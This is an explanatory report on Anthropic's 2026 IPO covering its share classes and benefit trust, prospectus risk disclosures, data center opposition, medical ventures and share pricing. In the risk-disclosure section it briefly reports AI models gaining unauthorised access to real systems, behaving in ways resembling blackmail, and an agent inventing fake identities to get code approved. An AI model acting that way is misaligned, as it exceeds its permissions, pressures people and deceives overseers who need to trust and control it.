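Anthropic's founders share control of the company with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in it. The cover of Anthropic's prospectus lists the classes of stock through which both hold power. IPO investors could buy only Class A.

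| Class | Held by | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public and other investors | One per share |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the total on general matters |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board |

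Classes E, F and T carry no right to profits. Because the founders always have 50.1% of the general vote, a fund that bought a tenth of all Class A shares would have at most about 5% of that vote. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the arrangement with founder control at other companies. Zuckerberg's company, Meta, has no equivalent of the trust that chooses most of Anthropic's directors.

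Investors did not have these terms in August. In the second quarter, PitchBook (2026) had scored Anthropic's governance at 8.0 and expected the score to be between 5.5 and 8.5 after the prospectus, the widest range of any item it rated. PitchBook did not know whether the founders would have control or whether the trust would keep its status.

If Anthropic's safety team advised against releasing a finished model that would earn billions of dollars, Amodei and his executives could hold it back without asking shareholders. A majority of the board could replace Amodei or order the release. The founders could not directly prevent this with their votes, because they do not elect the trust's directors.

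If Amodei wanted to release the model and the trust objected, the trustees could not forbid the release themselves. They would have to persuade the directors they had elected to vote against it, or replace them with others who would, which could take time. A vacant seat might also decide the outcome. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, lists the board's members as of October 7. Common shareholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, preferred shareholders had elected Yasmin Razavi, and the trust had elected Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. A fourth director would have given the trust a majority, but that seat was vacant. If the trust's three directors had voted to stop a release and the other three had voted for it, Dario Amodei, as chief executive, would have broken the tie.

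Stockholders can also limit the trust's power. Its designers wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could check the trustees, and that the required supermajority would grow over time. Fortune reported in June 2026 that a supermajority of investors could end the trust altogether. The trust agreement is not public. By Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees together can now overrule the trust. If a supermajority is counted in general votes, outside investors cannot reach one without the founders.

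The trust therefore has the most power when the founders disagree or have left. Mowshowitz expects it to run Anthropic once enough of them have left, but he thinks it looks like a body meant for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. For now, it is mainly Amodei and his co-founders who decide whether to hold back a profitable model.

This only partly answers an investor's worry about the mission. Public shareholders cannot force Anthropic to release a model or stop it from releasing one recklessly. Their best evidence is the founders' past behavior, which gives them reason to expect that Anthropic will sometimes give up revenue. It refused the Pentagon's terms at the risk of losing far more than the contract, and it accepted a delay to its next model that no law required. Neither decision stopped the company from growing, so they do not show what the founders would do if putting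 safety first threatened its survival.

### Whether the prospectus plays down the danger

Judging by its length, the risk section of Anthropic's prospectus seems forthcoming. According to Mills, it runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in the filing for Meta's IPO. Mills called Anthropic's risk factors the wildest in history. Ortutay found that Anthropic's risks took up 93 pages and SpaceX's took up 38.

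Mowshowitz, by contrast, argues that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats most alignment problems as ordinary engineering, and plays down the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. He thinks the company wants credit for a great mission while sounding as much like a normal business as possible.

Length is weak evidence against him, since many of the 69,800 words concern staff, competition and taxes. The specific admissions are stronger evidence, because a company set on hiding the danger would have left out at least some of them. Anthropic told buyers that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems, that models including its own had behaved in ways that resembled blackmail, and that autonomous work could outpace human review. It also said that fears of catastrophe exist "within our organization".

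Mowshowitz's complaint about tone is still fair. Amodei has said publicly that there is at least a one in ten chance of AI destroying humanity, and an investor who read only that advanced systems "could pose" such a risk would not guess that the chief executive considers it so likely. Mowshowitz also credits the company, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), with taking bold stands at substantial cost and having a relatively strong safety culture, though he considers that culture inadequate.

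In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) criticizes the prospectus for presenting harms such as lost jobs or rogue agents only as risks to Anthropic. The prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once, in passing, and omits the loss of skills among people who depend on it. Chakravorti, the dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", that would describe how the company's products could harm everyone else.

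A prospectus exists to warn investors, so this criticism applies more to the disclosure rules than to Anthropic. Several of Chakravorti's examples, which come from a register of AI harms he assembled with Oxfam, also have little to do with the company. They include a person in the Netherlands wrongly flagged by a fraud algorithm and a Kenyan worker who labelled toxic content. His argument about Anthropic's legal form is stronger. Delaware law requires a public benefit corporation to report periodically on how it has served the people it affects, and he says Anthropic's disclosures describe effort rather than results.

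Investors have a practical interest in such a report. Shareholders can't lose more than they paid for their shares, so if an accident did more damage than Anthropic and its insurers could pay for, the victims would bear the rest. Governments usually respond to such losses with new taxes, rules or liability, which would then cost shareholders money.

### Safety as a selling point

Ortutay writes that Anthropic also courts businesses by emphasising its caution, and that the combination of AI's great risk and great potential is in some ways the company's main selling point.

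The argument is most convincing for the kinds of safety that customers notice. A bank that lets an AI agent change its software wants one that stays within its permissions, reports its actions honestly and does not leak data. An agent that invents fake identities to get its code approved is a worse product. Safety spending and sales support each other here because work on these problems makes Claude more useful to customers.

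Customers have less reason to pay for protection against catastrophes. If Anthropic prevents someone from using Claude to make a biological weapon, everyone benefits, including people who buy from OpenAI or use a free Chinese model. A law firm choosing between two equally reliable assistants gains almost nothing extra by paying the company that took this precaution. It may even prefer the other assistant if Claude's filters sometimes block legitimate work.

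There are no public figures on how much of Anthropic's revenue depends on its reputation for safety. Sales growth slowed in August and September, just after the test incidents became public, but it recovered in October, when AISI and Anthropic published the most damaging details. The incidents probably had little effect on sales. This suggests that most customers did not choose Claude mainly for its safety record, or that they did not think the tests were very relevant to the product they used.

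## Public hostility to AI and the promise of medical benefits

Most Americans were already uneasy about AI when Anthropic's executives met investors, and many were trying to stop the construction of new data centers. Anthropic reportedly answered that more use of AI in healthcare and biology would ease some of this hostility. That may improve attitudes to AI in general, but it is much less likely to reduce opposition to data centers, and that opposition could cost the company money soonest.

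### What people object to

Since 2021, Pew Research Center has polled Americans on how they feel about the increased use of AI in daily life. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reports that 52% were more concerned than excited in June 2026, while 9% were more excited than concerned. The concerned share rose from 38% to 52% between 2022 and 2023, soon after ChatGPT came out, and has barely changed since. General unease about AI was therefore well established before the August meetings.

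Opinion about data centers was changing much faster. *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) compares Pew's January results with those from 10,548 adults surveyed between July 20 and August 9, just before the Journal's article. The table's figures on jobs and safety come from a late-September AP-NORC Center poll of 2,140 adults, described in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) and *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). The last row comes from a May Gallup poll, summarised in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026).

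| Worry | Question, in short | Answer | Earlier answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | How important is it for the government to protect US workers? | About 80% say extremely or very important | |
| Safety | How important is it for the government to keep AI under human control? | About 80% say extremely or very important | |
| Electricity bills | Are data centers mostly good or bad for home energy costs? | 50% say mostly bad | 38% in January |
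| Environment | Are they mostly good or bad for the environment? | 54% say mostly bad | 39% in January |
| Life near a data center | Are they mostly good or bad for people's quality of life nearby? | 49% say mostly bad | 30% in January |
| A local AI data center | Do you favor or oppose building one in your area? | About 70% oppose it, 48% strongly | |

The two 80% figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because few people would tell a pollster that protecting workers is unimportant. It is more informative that only about half gave the same importance to promoting technological innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. In the same poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that he could picture self-driving trucks on the interstate around the clock. People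 outside the United States also worry about jobs. Lippert (2026), in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, found pessimism about employment and inequality across 37 countries.

Opponents of data centers are more concerned with their own neighbourhoods. Their reasons, they told Gallup, included water use (18%), energy use (18%) and higher utility bills (15%), according to Pluribus News' *Data centers plunge in popularity as energy costs rise*. Gallup found 71% opposition to data centers, higher than the 2001 peak of 63% for nuclear power plants. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reported that Americans had also become more concerned about AI's effects on the environment within a year.

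Some of the change since January may come from people learning that data centers exist. In its detailed January results, Pew Research Center (2026) put the share who thought data centers were mostly bad for the environment at 53% rather than 39%, probably because these results leave out the quarter or so of adults who had not heard of data centers. Among those who had heard a lot about data centers, 67% thought they were bad for home energy costs, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little, according to Pew Research Center's *Views of data centers’ impact are more negative*. But people often first hear about data centers because a developer wants to build one nearby, so this gap doesn't prove that information alone turns people against them.

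The industry's best local argument for data centers has been jobs. In January, 34% of people familiar with data centers thought the centers were good for local jobs, and 20% thought they were bad. By August, the share of all adults who thought data centers were bad for local jobs had risen from 15% to 24%.

### How many projects opponents have stopped

Three organisations count contested data centers, and their totals differ widely. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, counts projects that local opposition has blocked or delayed. Its report *Q1 2026* gives the first-quarter figures, and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives the second-quarter figures. The climate company Relae counts only projects that opposition has stopped (Johnson, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*, 2026). Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top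 $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports cancellations that its research service found in public records, local media and financial information.

| Period in 2026 | Who counted | What they counted | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
| Second quarter | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
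| Third quarter | Relae | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |
| Third quarter | Heatmap News | Canceled | | About $130 billion |
| First three quarters | Heatmap News | Canceled | | At least $260 billion |

Data Center Watch reported that the value of affected projects fell by almost half between the first and second quarters, while Heatmap reported as many cancellations in the third quarter as in the whole first half. Both can be right, because a project that residents delay in February may not be cancelled until August.

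Relae's narrower count also rose, from seven projects in the third quarter of 2025 to 16 a year later. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that local governments formally rejected seven of the 16 and ruled out four through zoning bans, and that developers withdrew the other five.

Heatmap considers its total too low because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment. However, the AI industry may lose less than that total, because a developer who gives up on one town can build in another, and some proposals would have failed anyway. Construction starts were still climbing in October despite the cancellations, according to Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring*.

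The future risk is larger. Heatmap found that projects worth about $1 trillion faced sustained or meaningful opposition, and that about half of the projects that faced opposition in 2026 were canceled. At that rate, the industry would lose about another $500 billion of planned construction. The rate may not hold for the biggest projects, whose developers have more money and political support.

Investors in August had only the first-quarter figures, but these already showed a national movement. The number of active opposition groups had more than doubled in three months, and the groups operated in 49 states. Legislators had filed more than 300 data center bills in six weeks, and Maine had come within one House vote of a statewide ban.

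### The pledges in Texas and Georgia

Candidates who shared this opposition won two governorships in the November elections. Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Governor Greg Abbott in Texas, had promised an "immediate moratorium on data centers" until the Legislature passed "real protections" for Texans. Bickerton (2026), in *Texas hits brakes on data centers — and Elon Musk’s plans*, reports that she wants the new law to require data center companies to hire skilled union labor and to stop using non-disclosure agreements. Texas has more working data centers than any state except Virginia, and about a quarter of the country's planned AI construction is there.

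Her pledge would extend a pause that began before she won. Foxhall (2026) reports in *Under Hinojosa, Texas data center approvals could stay paused* that she wants the moratorium to last until the Legislature meets in January and acts. Its regular session lasts 140 days, so the pause could continue into late spring, or longer if lawmakers can't agree on a law.

In Georgia, Keisha Lance Bottoms also campaigned on a moratorium but has been more cautious since. In early December she promised an executive order pausing tax incentives for data centers and said she would urge lawmakers to end the state sales-tax exemption on data center equipment. *Data center crackdown emerges as Keisha Lance Bottoms’ first big test* (Bluestein, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) notes that she did not mention the moratorium, though her aides say she remains committed to it. Local governments control most permits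 and zoning. Attorneys at Eversheds Sutherland doubt that a governor can stop construction statewide by executive order, but think a temporary or narrower pause is possible with the help of the legislature, where Republicans control the Senate.

Repealing the tax exemption would be easier to defend in court and would substantially raise developers' costs. On a $10 billion project with $8 billion of chips and other equipment, Georgia's 4% state sales tax would add about $320 million, and the owner would owe tax again each time it replaced the chips. This would probably push some projects to other states, but building in Georgia would still be possible. Hansen (2026), in *How will Georgia's data center deluge fare after midterm elections?*, adds that investors' declining enthusiasm for the industry could slow development in the state.

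Anthropic has a direct interest in what happens in Texas because in November 2025 it announced a $50 billion plan to build data centers with Fluidstack, starting in Texas and New York. New York has since launched the country's first statewide moratorium on new hyperscale (very large) data centers, one of several restrictions covered in *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026). A halt to new approvals might not affect sites that already have permits, but it could prevent Anthropic from expanding them or adding others nearby.

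A national moratorium would be far more serious because developers could not avoid it by moving to another state. ABC News reported in November that the election had given new momentum to an earlier effort in Congress to pass one. President Trump strongly supports data centers, so a moratorium is unlikely to become law while he is in office.

### How hostility reaches Anthropic's accounts

A blocked data center matters to Anthropic mainly if the company was counting on using it. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an interview that predates the prospectus, PitchBook's Rolfes said that when capacity arrives late, Anthropic has to limit customers' use, delay taking on new customers, or buy scarcer and perhaps more expensive computing power elsewhere. The first two reduce growth and the third reduces profit.

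Suppose Anthropic is due to start renting a data center for $1 billion a quarter, and local opposition delays it by three months. If Anthropic rents the same capacity elsewhere at a price 50% higher, the delay costs it $500 million. If it can't find any, it may have to turn customers away. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in about $6.80 of revenue for every dollar it spent on computing to serve customers. At that ratio, losing $1 billion of serving capacity would cost it $6.8 billion in sales. Anthropic would more likely shift machines from research to serving customers, which would protect sales at first but could leave its next model behind a competitor's.

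Anthropic's many suppliers give it what Rolfes called "some cushion, but not unlimited cushion." He advised investors to ask how much of the capacity contracted for 2027 and 2028 was under construction, when it would have power, and who would bear the cost of delays. A site with a signed contract may still lack a permit or a grid connection. The risk of delays is greater after 2027 than in the coming year because more of the later capacity still needs approval.

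If opposition slowed construction for every AI company, the resulting shortage of computing power could help Anthropic in one respect. The price of AI would fall more slowly, and Anthropic, which has already reserved a lot of computing power, would suffer less than a small competitor that had not.

Public hostility can also hurt Anthropic's finances by leading to stricter laws, which can delay models and make the company liable for harm. Evidence that hostility has lost Anthropic customers is harder to find. A business is unlikely to give up a useful programming tool because voters dislike data centers, and Anthropic's growth recovered in October, when data centers were a prominent issue in major election campaigns. Anthropic is probably more likely to lose customers that deal directly with a wary public, such as hospitals and schools.

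### What Anthropic offers in healthcare and biology

According to 凤凰网, Anthropic pitched its medical work as relieving only part of the negative feeling toward AI. PYMNTS puts it more strongly, writing that Anthropic expects the work to improve public sentiment. Neither account mentions any evidence from executives or any date by which they expected opinion to change.

Amodei, who trained as a biophysicist, predicted in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI could achieve 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in biology and medicine within five to ten years. Anthropic then began to build a business in the field.

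| Product or acquisition | Date | What it does | Result reported at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude for Life Sciences | October 2025 | Connects Claude to laboratory software and scientific databases, so that researchers can review studies, analyse data and draft protocols | Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.83 on a test about laboratory protocols, and people scored 0.79 |
| Claude for Healthcare | January 2026 | Helps hospitals and insurers check coverage rules, handle billing codes and sort patients' messages; lets US subscribers ask about their own health records | Test scores, but no results for patients |
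| Coefficient Bio | April 2026 | A startup developing AI for drug discovery, which Anthropic reportedly bought for about $400 million in shares | None public |

Coefficient Bio was less than a year old when Anthropic bought it. Its founders came from a group at the drug company Genentech that used computers to design drugs, so Anthropic was paying mainly for a small team's expertise. The reported price was about 0.1% of Anthropic's February valuation.

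Anthropic's customers include the drug companies Sanofi, AbbVie and Novo Nordisk. Novo Nordisk, which makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy, says Claude cut the time needed to draft a clinical study report, the long document that sets out a trial's results, from more than ten weeks to about ten minutes. Staff still have to check the draft. The time saving is real, but both companies benefit from publicising it, and it doesn't show that Claude helps find effective drugs faster.

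Anthropic does not appear to have disclosed its revenue from healthcare and biology. Press accounts of the prospectus divide revenue by quarter and customer size, not by industry. Healthcare and biology revenue is probably much smaller than revenue from programming. Rolfes treated healthcare as a future test, saying Anthropic had to show that it could turn its existing relationships in regulated industries into large, repeatable deployments. For now, the medical work matters to investors more as an argument about reputation and future growth than as a source of profit.

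### From a medical benefit to a better opinion

The pitch will work only if the tools produce benefits, people notice those benefits and credit AI for them, and this changes what they think of AI companies or data centers.

There is already some evidence that AI can help patients. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) studied 39,849 visits to Penda Health clinics in Nairobi, where some clinicians had an AI tool that warned them of possible mistakes. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The share of patients who later said they felt no better did not differ significantly between the two groups. The tool used a model from OpenAI, which also helped run the study.

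New drugs take much longer. The industry group BIO calculated in *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* that successful drugs took an average of 10.5 years to go from first human trial to approval, and that only 7.9% of drugs entering trials succeeded. At that pace, a drug designed by Coefficient Bio's team that entered trials in 2027 would reach patients around 2037. AI can speed up the laboratory work before trials and the paperwork around them, but doctors still have to wait to see how a drug affects people. Saving ten weeks on a report shortens a 10.5-year process by less than 2%.

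One of the most advanced examples is rentosertib, a drug for a fatal lung disease. Insilico Medicine used AI to find the drug's target and to design the drug. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, lung function improved slightly in those on the highest dose and declined in those on a placebo. Insilico published the result in 2025, about six years after starting the project, but the trial was too small to establish that the drug works.

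Voters and governors will decide about data centers much sooner. The Texas Legislature meets in January, and Anthropic needs much of its new capacity before 2031. Only benefits that arrive quickly, such as fewer errors or shorter waits, could influence those decisions.

Benefits that arrive quickly are often hard to notice. A patient whose insurer approves a scan two days sooner may never learn that software was involved. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026), Pew's most detailed poll on the subject, suggests that people accept AI most readily where its effects are least dramatic. Of 3,488 adults surveyed in June, 78% were open to AI translating for patients, usually with a person checking the result. But 60% were uncomfortable with AI in their own care for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, twice the share who were comfortable.

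The same poll is the best available evidence on whether medical progress has already won people over. Of those polled, 37% expected AI to lead to better health outcomes for patients, 36% expected worse outcomes and 26% expected little difference. These views have hardly changed since 2022, although AI has improved enormously and its medical uses have been widely publicized.

The shifts within age groups were larger and went in opposite directions. Among people aged 65 and over, the share expecting better outcomes rose by eight points to 42%. This is encouraging for Anthropic, because older people use healthcare most, and some of them may be judging from experience. Among adults under 30, the share expecting worse outcomes rose from 29% to 45%. Among upper-income adults, 55% expected AI to improve patients' health, compared with 25% of lower-income adults. The pitch may therefore work best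 with people who are already fairly positive.

Even patients who notice an improvement may not credit AI, because a drug designed with Claude would carry the name of Novo Nordisk or Sanofi and a doctor would prescribe it. In the web version of the Pew report, Pasquini (2026) highlights that 47% of Americans expect AI to worsen relations between patients and doctors, while only 10% expect it to improve them. Many people may therefore blame AI for rushed appointments while crediting their doctor for good results.

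Personal experience of one drug could not change national opinion much. About 19 million American adults would have to change their minds to lower the "more concerned" share from 52% to 45%. A drug for a disease with one million patients would directly help fewer than 0.4% of adults. News of a cure could reach many more people, but it would compete with news about layoffs and electricity prices.

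The weakest step in the argument is the one from medicine to data centers. Someone who opposes a data center because of water use or electricity bills can welcome a new cancer drug and still oppose the data center. As a rough comparison, doctors had used radiation to treat cancer for a century when local opposition to nuclear power plants reached 63%. A pollster could test the connection by telling half the respondents about a medical advance made with AI, then asking everyone about a data center in their area.

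In February 2026, Anthropic promised to pay for the grid upgrades its data centers need and to cover any increases they cause in consumers' electricity prices. This addresses opponents' stated concerns more directly than the promise of medical benefits does, and residents could eventually check it against their bills. But Anthropic rents much of its computing power in buildings that other companies own, where it has less control over such costs, and the promise doesn't address concerns about jobs or the pace of AI.

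### Errors, privacy and biological weapons

Expanding in medicine could also increase hostility. In Pew's survey, the least popular of eight possible uses of AI was deciding on health insurance claims. Only 5% would let AI do this alone, and 46% wanted it to have no part. Anthropic sells Claude for Healthcare to insurers as well as hospitals, and one use it promotes is reviewing requests for prior authorisation, an insurer's approval before treatment. Anthropic can reply that Claude also helps doctors appeal against refusals, and that Claude prepares the case while a person decides, though that distinction may not reassure patients who are refused treatment.

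An AI model can identify medical conditions accurately and still give patients poor help. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,298 people in Britain read descriptions of medical problems and were asked what was wrong and what to do. The AI models identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when working alone. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35% of cases, no better than a group that used whatever sources they normally would. Some users left out important details, and others misunderstood or ignored the models' answers.

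The study used models from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. Doctors make mistakes too, and many people have no doctor to ask. About three in ten Americans told Pew that AI could improve access to healthcare. The Nairobi results suggest that it is safer to start with a tool for trained clinicians, who can reject bad advice.

About half of Americans also expect AI to make patients' health information less secure. Anthropic says users choose whether to connect their records to Claude and can disconnect them later, and that it does not train models on this data. It offers hospitals a version designed to meet US health privacy law. These protections limit what Anthropic does with the information but cannot rule out a break-in, and a stolen medical history can't be replaced the way a stolen credit card can.

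The most serious objection is that knowledge that helps people design drugs can also help them make biological weapons. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic tested this risk by asking people to write plans for acquiring such a weapon. Those who had the model's help scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those who had only the internet. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out a serious danger and released the model with its stricter safeguards, including filters for dangerous biological requests.

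Filters create a problem for the medical business because vaccine researchers and attackers may ask similar questions. If Anthropic blocks too much, it loses the scientists it hopes to serve, but to make exceptions for them it has to verify who they are. That is easier with a large drug company than with a student or a small laboratory. A company that refused all work in biology would avoid some of the risk of misuse, but its general models would still contain much of the same knowledge. Anthropic has good reason to pay for strong safeguards whether or not the medical pitch succeeds, because one attack planned with Claude's help could damage public opinion more than many years of useful medical research could repair.

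## What investors paid

On November 18, 2026, three months after the early investor meetings, Anthropic priced its shares at $83 each. That valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, roughly 55% more than in May but a quarter less than some of its backers had expected in August. By December 3 the shares were trading at about $121, which put the valuation above what those backers had expected.

### Two ways to count the shares

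The August figure came from a handful of Anthropic's backers, who told the Financial Times that they expected an October listing at $2 trillion or more (Gerut, *Anthropic needs to bring in Amazon-style earnings*, Fortune, August 14, 2026). Because they already owned part of the company, a high expected price was in their interest.

Reports valued Anthropic very differently at the price range it set on November 10. Morrow and Gold gave a maximum of $1.4 trillion, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) put the valuation at $1.02 trillion in a headline. The two figures differ because they are based on different share counts. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reported about 13.4 billion shares after the offering. At $83 each, those shares were worth $1.1 trillion. The usual figure of $1.5 trillion implies about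 18 billion shares, presumably including those that Anthropic will issue to employees with stock awards and to holders of convertible notes.

The wider count better reflects what buyers paid, since the people it adds will also own part of the company. Private funding rounds normally use it too, so May's $965 billion is best compared with $1.5 trillion.

### The delay from September to November

In August, people close to Anthropic expected it to file publicly by the end of the month and list by early October. The filing date soon moved to after Labor Day, September 7, according to Reuters' *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*. The share marketplace Forge later expected marketing to begin in mid-October at the earliest.

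Anthropic filed on October 26 and published its price range 15 days later, the minimum wait before a road show. So the delay came before the filing, although a version of the prospectus had existed since at least late September.

Anthropic is not known to have explained the delay. It said in June that the offering would follow the SEC's review and depend on "market conditions and other factors". A long review may have caused the delay, and the SEC's letters to the company may show whether it did when they are published later in December. Market conditions are a less convincing explanation, because Anthropic went ahead in November while AI shares were falling and, as Ortutay reports, several other technology companies had withdrawn their IPOs.

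In September, the latest accounts would have been those for the very strong second quarter. Because of the delay, investors in November could also see the third quarter's slower growth and operating loss.

### Price compared with revenue

AllMind calculated the multiples for May and for a $2 trillion valuation on May's revenue. The "roughly 40 times" figure comes from Reuters, as relayed by Dina (2026) in *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*. The other multiples are the valuation divided by the revenue shown.

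| Date | Valuation | Revenue used | Valuation ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | $965 billion | May run rate, $47 billion | 20.5 |
| August (backers' expectation) | $2 trillion | May run rate, $47 billion | 42.6 |
| August (backers' expectation) | $2 trillion | July run rate, $65 billion | 31 |
| November 10 (top of the range) | $1.4 trillion | Third-quarter revenue × 4, $67.8 billion | 21 |
| November 18 | $1.5 trillion | Third-quarter revenue × 4, $67.8 billion | 22 |
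| November 18 | $1.5 trillion | October run rate, $81 billion | 18.5 |
| November 24 | About $1.5 trillion | Revenue over the previous 12 months | Roughly 40 |

The revenue measures cover different periods. The run rate is based on about a month of sales, the third-quarter pace on three months and the last row on a full year. Because Anthropic is growing so fast, a longer period gives a lower revenue figure and makes the shares look more expensive, so the same $1.5 trillion can be 18.5 or 40 times revenue.

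The valuation was 25% lower at the offering than in August, and the revenue figure used to calculate the multiple was 44% higher. The fall in the multiple, from about 43 times revenue to 22, therefore overstates how much investors lowered their valuation of the company.

The fairest comparison uses run-rate revenue at both dates. On that measure, IPO buyers paid about a tenth less for each dollar of revenue than private investors had paid in May. A lower multiple makes sense because Anthropic was growing more slowly by the IPO.

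### The profits that $2 trillion would require

In Fortune, Gerut compared the $2 trillion figure with profit instead of revenue. The average company in the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies listed on the Nasdaq exchange, traded at about 34 times its profit over the past year and 25 times its expected profit for the next. Gerut calculated that at those multiples, a company worth $2 trillion would need annual profit of $59 billion to $79 billion. Amazon had earned $77.7 billion in its latest financial year, while Anthropic was only just reaching an operating profit.

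Amazon's profits partly reflect Anthropic's valuation. Amazon reported net income of $62.6 billion in the second quarter. Its pre-tax income that quarter included $53.4 billion from outside its operations, primarily from its investments in Anthropic.

The calculation assumes that Anthropic should trade like an average large technology company straight away. But investors pay more for a company growing as fast as Anthropic was, because they expect its profit to multiply. Avery Marquez of Renaissance Capital, which specialises in IPOs, called the $2 trillion "definitely jolting" but told Gerut it would seem less crazy if Anthropic got close to profitability. She also said nobody had settled which financial measures suited such a company.

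The reply from growth can be put in numbers. Suppose that investors want a return of 10% a year, and that in five years Anthropic trades at the average 25 times expected profit:

profit needed = price today × 1.10⁵ ÷ 25

At the offering valuation of $1.5 trillion, Anthropic would need a profit of about $97 billion a year. If it kept 30% of its revenue as profit, between Apple's 27% and Alphabet's 33%, it would need revenue of about $322 billion, nearly five times its third-quarter pace. Reaching that would take growth of 37% a year. At a $2 trillion valuation, it would need a profit of $129 billion and growth of about 45% a year.

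Growth of 37% a year is far below any rate Anthropic has reported, though few companies this size sustain it for five years. Investors who expect that growth therefore don't need Anthropic to have a large profit today. They do need it to earn profits on Amazon's scale later, and the wait raises the amount because they also want a return for those years.

### Demand and proceeds

Strong demand let Anthropic raise both the price and the size of the offering. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that the company sold 980 million shares instead of the planned 825 million, at $5 above the top of the price range. The banks then used their option to sell another 147 million. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that the company set aside up to 20% of the shares for individual investors, who had been excluded from the August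 meetings.

*Anthropic hopes to surpass SpaceX's record IPO raise* (Wheatley, 2026) reported that executives privately hoped in August to match or beat SpaceX's June offering, then the largest ever. They succeeded in the amount raised but not in the valuation.

| | SpaceX, June 2026 | Anthropic, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation at the offering price | $1.77 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| Raised at pricing | $75 billion | $81.3 billion |
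| Raised with the banks' extra shares | $85.7 billion | $93.5 billion |
| First fell below the offering price | After about a month | On the fourth trading day |

Seven strategic partners, including Google and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of non-voting stock at the same price. That brought the total raised to $119.5 billion, according to *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn* (Dina, 2026). Their purchases are weaker evidence of demand for the stock than the rest of the money raised, because Google and Nvidia supply Anthropic with computing power and gain from its spending.

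Part of the total went to existing shareholders. Anthropic (2026) announced that they were selling 23.6 million of the original 980 million shares, worth about $2 billion. The sellers were co-founders, and Dario and Daniela Amodei each sold more than $280 million of stock. Anthropic received about $117.6 billion before fees, including $38 billion from the extra shares and the partners' purchase. Adding that $38 billion to the earlier estimate of $211 billion in cash and investments, which left it out, gives about $250 billion. In the example of flat revenue and rising computing bills, the extra $38 billion would fund the company for roughly seven more months, until early 2031.

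### When existing holders may sell

Before an IPO, existing holders usually agree to a lock-up, a period during which they may not sell their shares. Investors had been expected to ask about lock-ups in August. They had reason to, because SpaceX's first lock-up ended that month, which more than doubled the number of its shares available for trading. The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* reported that Anthropic was considering longer lock-ups than usual.

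Anthropic chose to release shares in stages, which MarketWatch lists from the prospectus.

| Date | Shares that holders may begin to sell |
|---|---|
| November 19, 2026 | Up to 315 million, held by staff and by directors other than the founders |
| December 15 | Up to 303 million |
| January 5, 2027 | 303 million |
| January 19 | 353 million |
| February 2 | 353 million |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | 1.7 billion |

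On the first day, employees and the others in their group could sell at most 10% of their combined holdings. More shares become eligible for sale after each set of quarterly results.

The IPO covered about 8.4% of all shares. By February 2, the number that can trade will have risen from 1.13 billion to as many as 2.75 billion. Michael Kramer, the fund manager who wrote the MarketWatch article, expects the extra supply to push the price down. However, the release schedule was public before anyone bought, so buyers could account for it in the price they paid. The price should fall on a release date only if holders sell more than the market expected.

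### Trading since November 19

Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* that the shares opened at $111.50, briefly valuing Anthropic at more than $2 trillion. They were back near $97 within half an hour, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). Prices marked "about" in the table are calculated from percentage changes or were rounded in press reports.

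| Date | Closing price | Change on the day | Other events |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 19 | $97.17 | +17% from the offering price | The Nasdaq Composite index fell 2.3% |
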